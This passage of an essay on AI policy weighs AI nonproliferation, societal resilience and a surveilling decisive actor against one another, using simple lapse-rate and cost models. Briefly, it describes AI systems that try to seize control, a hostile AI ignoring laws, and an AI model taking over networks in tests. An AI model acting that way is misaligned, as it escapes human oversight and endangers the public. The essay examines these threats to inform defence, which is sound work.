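A defended world could still be the best choice if the alternatives decay faster. One alternative is AI nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI out of most people's hands. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a version in 2025, and they doubt that defense can win in biology or critical infrastructure. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* describes three parts of their plan: governments would track advanced chips, companies would lock down the weights of dangerous models (the numbers that make up a trained model), and safeguards would stop the models from helping with attacks.

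Toner accepts the danger but, like Bernardi and colleagues, expects controls to become harder to maintain as AI gets cheaper to reproduce. The best models keep getting more expensive to build, but helping a novice make a dangerous virus takes only a fixed level of ability. A regulator who watched only the most expensive models would therefore soon miss cheaper ones that could give the same help.

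Suppose an ability costs $100 million to reproduce today and the cost falls tenfold every two years, roughly the drop that one company claimed for GPT-3. It would cost $1 million after four years and $10,000 after eight. Toner compares this decline to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium. Because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium, inspectors would eventually have to suspect anyone with a large plot of land.

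Kapoor and Narayanan likewise expect constant erosion. They think publicly available AI is at most a few months behind the most advanced AI. To widen that gap, governments would have to restrict open-weight models and perhaps even paid access to capable ones. Bernardi and colleagues add that such controls hinder beneficial uses.

Nuclear nonproliferation is the best evidence that a defense can last. Asterisk's *The puzzle of non-proliferation* recounts how the United States and the Soviet Union, although enemies, formed a tacit partnership that led to the 1968 treaty. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, and the arrangement has lasted longer than many of the defenses described earlier. It took inspections, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, but governments didn't have to rebuild it every few years.

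Nuclear non-proliferation also relied on controlling plutonium and enriched uranium, which are hard to get. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* finds no equivalent for AI. Computing power comes closest, because a single company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips. Such a chokepoint is easier to guard than millions of computers, but Kapoor and Narayanan warn that one breakthrough that made models cheaper to train could undo the whole system. The damage would be greater if countries had neglected their other defenses in the meantime.

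The institution that guards a chokepoint can also decay. Lawfare criticizes the American government's review of new AI models as an arbitrary process with unknown standards, obscure rules and contested legal authority. It suggests that passing may depend on good relations with the government at least as much as on safety. Reviewing models before release also does little about models that companies use internally.

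Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a separate plan for rival states, in which each would sabotage any other's attempt to dominate the world through AI. Each state would have to keep detecting the others' projects and maintain the means to damage them. This assumes that AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage, so countries that hardened their data centers would weaken the plan.

### Resilience has more places to fail

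Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience because many people and organizations provide it. They had already made it one of their main defenses against AI risks in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Whether having many providers makes protection last longer depends on the task.

Prevention can fail if a single country lapses. Suppose 100 countries each have to stop anyone from building a deadly virus, and each lapses one year in 100, independently of the others. At least one country will have lapsed in 63% of years. Detection can succeed with a single alarm. If ten laboratories could each catch the virus, and each is out of action 10% of the time, all ten would be out together only one ten-billionth of the time if their failures were independent. In practice they would fail together far more often, because the same recession or political movement can close many laboratories. Spreading the work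 therefore helps detection more than prevention, and it helps most when the participants have different funders.

Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a biological attack requires materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so defenders can intervene at several steps. They suggest screening orders for synthetic DNA more effectively and asking trusted experts to look for gaps. These measures work against human attackers whether or not they use AI, but they also need upkeep, since every new supplier has to join the screening.

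Kapoor and Narayanan's precedent from computing is less convincing. Freely available automated tools have long found flaws on a scale no human could match, and defenders made good use of them because they had better access to their own systems. But those tools did not take over whole networks without human help, which GPT-6.2 Astra has now done in tests. They accept that AI could upset the balance between attack and defense for a time and that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk.

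They also concede that governments have done little to build resilience. It needs legislators to fund it, agencies to cooperate, and someone to warn and advise thousands of local organizations. A president can restrict a few AI companies with far less help, which makes such restrictions tempting even if they work less well. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan called resilience the most neglected part of society's defenses against AI in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). So although nonproliferation may erode faster than resilience once it exists, resilience on the necessary scale has hardly begun.

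The two policies can work together. Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a dangerous ability's first appearance in an advanced model and its wide availability. During that time, defenders know what is coming. Governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying the ability's spread or by forecasting the ability earlier, which is a much smaller task than keeping it scarce forever.

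The upkeep model can be used to estimate roughly how much a longer buffer would help. Open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by about seven months in the test described earlier. At the full repair rate, defenders would close about 46% of the gap between their current and eventual protection in seven months, and 88% in two years. At the slow rate, they would close 18% and 50%, so a buffer of either length helps much less if defenders work slowly. Toner warns that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very quickly or if critical infrastructure proves very hard to fix.

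### What a decisive actor would have to maintain

Toner limits her argument to human misuse and is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that try to take control themselves. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, doubts that better cybersecurity, international coordination or resilience would be enough against such systems. This leaves drastic options such as forcibly preventing anyone from building them, which he also thinks people are unlikely to carry out well.

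*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that a defensive AI under human control is also at a disadvantage because it has to obey laws that a hostile AI can ignore. A police AI could act only after a crime and only within its own country. A government could give it more freedom, but an AI that may act anywhere, before any crime, starts to resemble a decisive actor.

Bostrom describes what such an actor might need. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to staff, who can question the wearer or send a police unit. Bostrom calculates that if this cost $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of world output. For today's population, the total would be about $1.1 trillion a year, more than 35 times the WHO and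 World Bank estimate for pandemic preparedness. He thinks the system might still save money by reducing crime. He offers it as an example of intensive surveillance and doesn't judge whether the benefits would outweigh the dangers.

This is an active defense on an enormous scale, and its staff would be looking for very rare targets. Suppose the AI wrongly flags one person in 100,000 each day. Staff would review about 80,000 false alarms a day, or roughly 30 million a year. If there were 30 real plots a year, only one alarm in a million would be genuine. People in the search experiments described earlier often missed targets that were far more common. AI could take over the reviewing, but then the actor's power would depend on an AI that somebody would have to keep trustworthy.

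Bostrom also considers building the system in advance and fully using it only once a threat appears. This would reduce everyday intrusion, but it might be the hardest version to keep ready. Like the crews at Minot, its operators would spend years handling nothing important, and they might then have hours or days to make the whole system work. Bostrom notes that even a system on standby would make oppression more likely, because the surveillance would already be in place for anyone who took control of it.

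A lapse could also do more damage than in a world with many defenders, because other countries have little reason to maintain their own defenses if everyone relies on one protector. Suppose a decisive actor lapses only one year in 50, but 90% of attacks succeed during a lapse. With random attacks at the earlier rate, the risk over a century would be about 17%, hardly better than the 19% for a defended world that lapses five times as often.

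Corruption would be worse than neglect. Bostrom warns that if a harmful ideology or special interest captured a world government, political progress might end, because the regime might never allow an experiment that could show a better way. Even without a coup, the government could become slow and bureaucratic or drift away from the public interest.

A decisive actor that never lets an attack through could still be permanently captured. To keep the chance of this below 19% over a century, the yearly chance would have to stay below about 0.21%, or one in 475. Few governments have gone 475 years without a revolution, coup or conquest. To match the 1% risk over a century of a defended world with no lapses, the yearly chance would have to be about one in 10,000. Advanced surveillance might make a government harder to overthrow, but it would protect a corrupt government equally well.

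The danger could be greatest at the beginning. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd worries about a world in which many people control AI systems that can improve themselves. He thinks the first to attack would probably win, and that ruthless people would move first because decent ones would hesitate to risk mass destruction. One commenter replied that if a first attack can win so easily, a well-meaning group could also use one to stop everybody else. Herd agrees that the same abilities would make this possible, but expects such an attack to be bloody and the people best suited to carry it out to put it off. If he is right, we can't assume that a decisive actor would start out benevolent and only later become corrupt.

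A defended world would also be easier to reverse. If its defenses began to fail, people could still create a central authority, though perhaps too late. A central authority with total surveillance would be much harder to dismantle. This favors trying the defended world first, unless its first failure is likely to be irreversible.

### Defense as a way to buy time

A defended world doesn't have to last forever if it lasts until people find something more durable. Herd similarly thinks a world with a handful of human-controlled superintelligent AIs might survive, but not indefinitely. He hopes governments would declare a moratorium on further development, use their own AI to enforce it, and share the benefits widely. They would then learn how to build an AI that reliably holds good values and let it govern. That AI would be another decisive actor, so his plan replaces the problem of upkeep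 with that of getting the AI's values right the first time.

Less drastic measures would replace some active defenses with ones that decay more slowly, though none would end upkeep altogether. Builders could design every building to keep its air clean, and programmers could replace the software that runs power and water systems with code that has far fewer ways to fail. Countries could agree on inspections for the most dangerous research while few laboratories can do it.

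Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that protection arrives before the danger or soon after it. He thinks even a short delay can help, but he warns that this approach doesn't solve the problem if protection is much harder to develop than destruction, or if destruction keeps the advantage permanently. In those cases, extra time would help only if people used it to change who can use the technology or how countries deal with one another.

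How much risk a temporary defense carries depends on how fast its replacement arrives. If a successful attack has a yearly chance a and the replacement has a yearly chance b, the chance that the attack comes first is roughly

a / (a + b)

In the century example, a is about 0.2% when attackers strike at random and 2% when they wait for lapses.

| Yearly chance that a durable replacement arrives | Attack comes first, random timing | Attack comes first, attackers wait |
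| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% (about 20 years on average) | 4% | 29% |
| 1% (about 100 years on average) | 17% | 67% |

The plan looks good if the replacement is about 20 years away and attackers can't spot lapses, but much worse if either assumption fails. Complacency could lead a society both to neglect its daily defenses and to lose interest in replacing them. The Cold War is a discouraging precedent, because deterrence gave the superpowers several decades without a nuclear war and they used little of that time to remove the danger.

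Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing a technology down can give people valuable time to shape its effects, but they object when preserving the status quo becomes the goal. A government could make the same mistake with defense if it counted each quiet year as a success without asking whether a replacement was any closer.

To use the time well, governments would need to say what they are waiting for and measure progress toward it. They could track the share of hospitals and schools with clean air, or the share of essential software written in memory-safe languages. They would also have to fund long-term improvements separately from daily upkeep, because a manager who is short of money will nearly always choose this month's patches over a ten-year rebuilding program.
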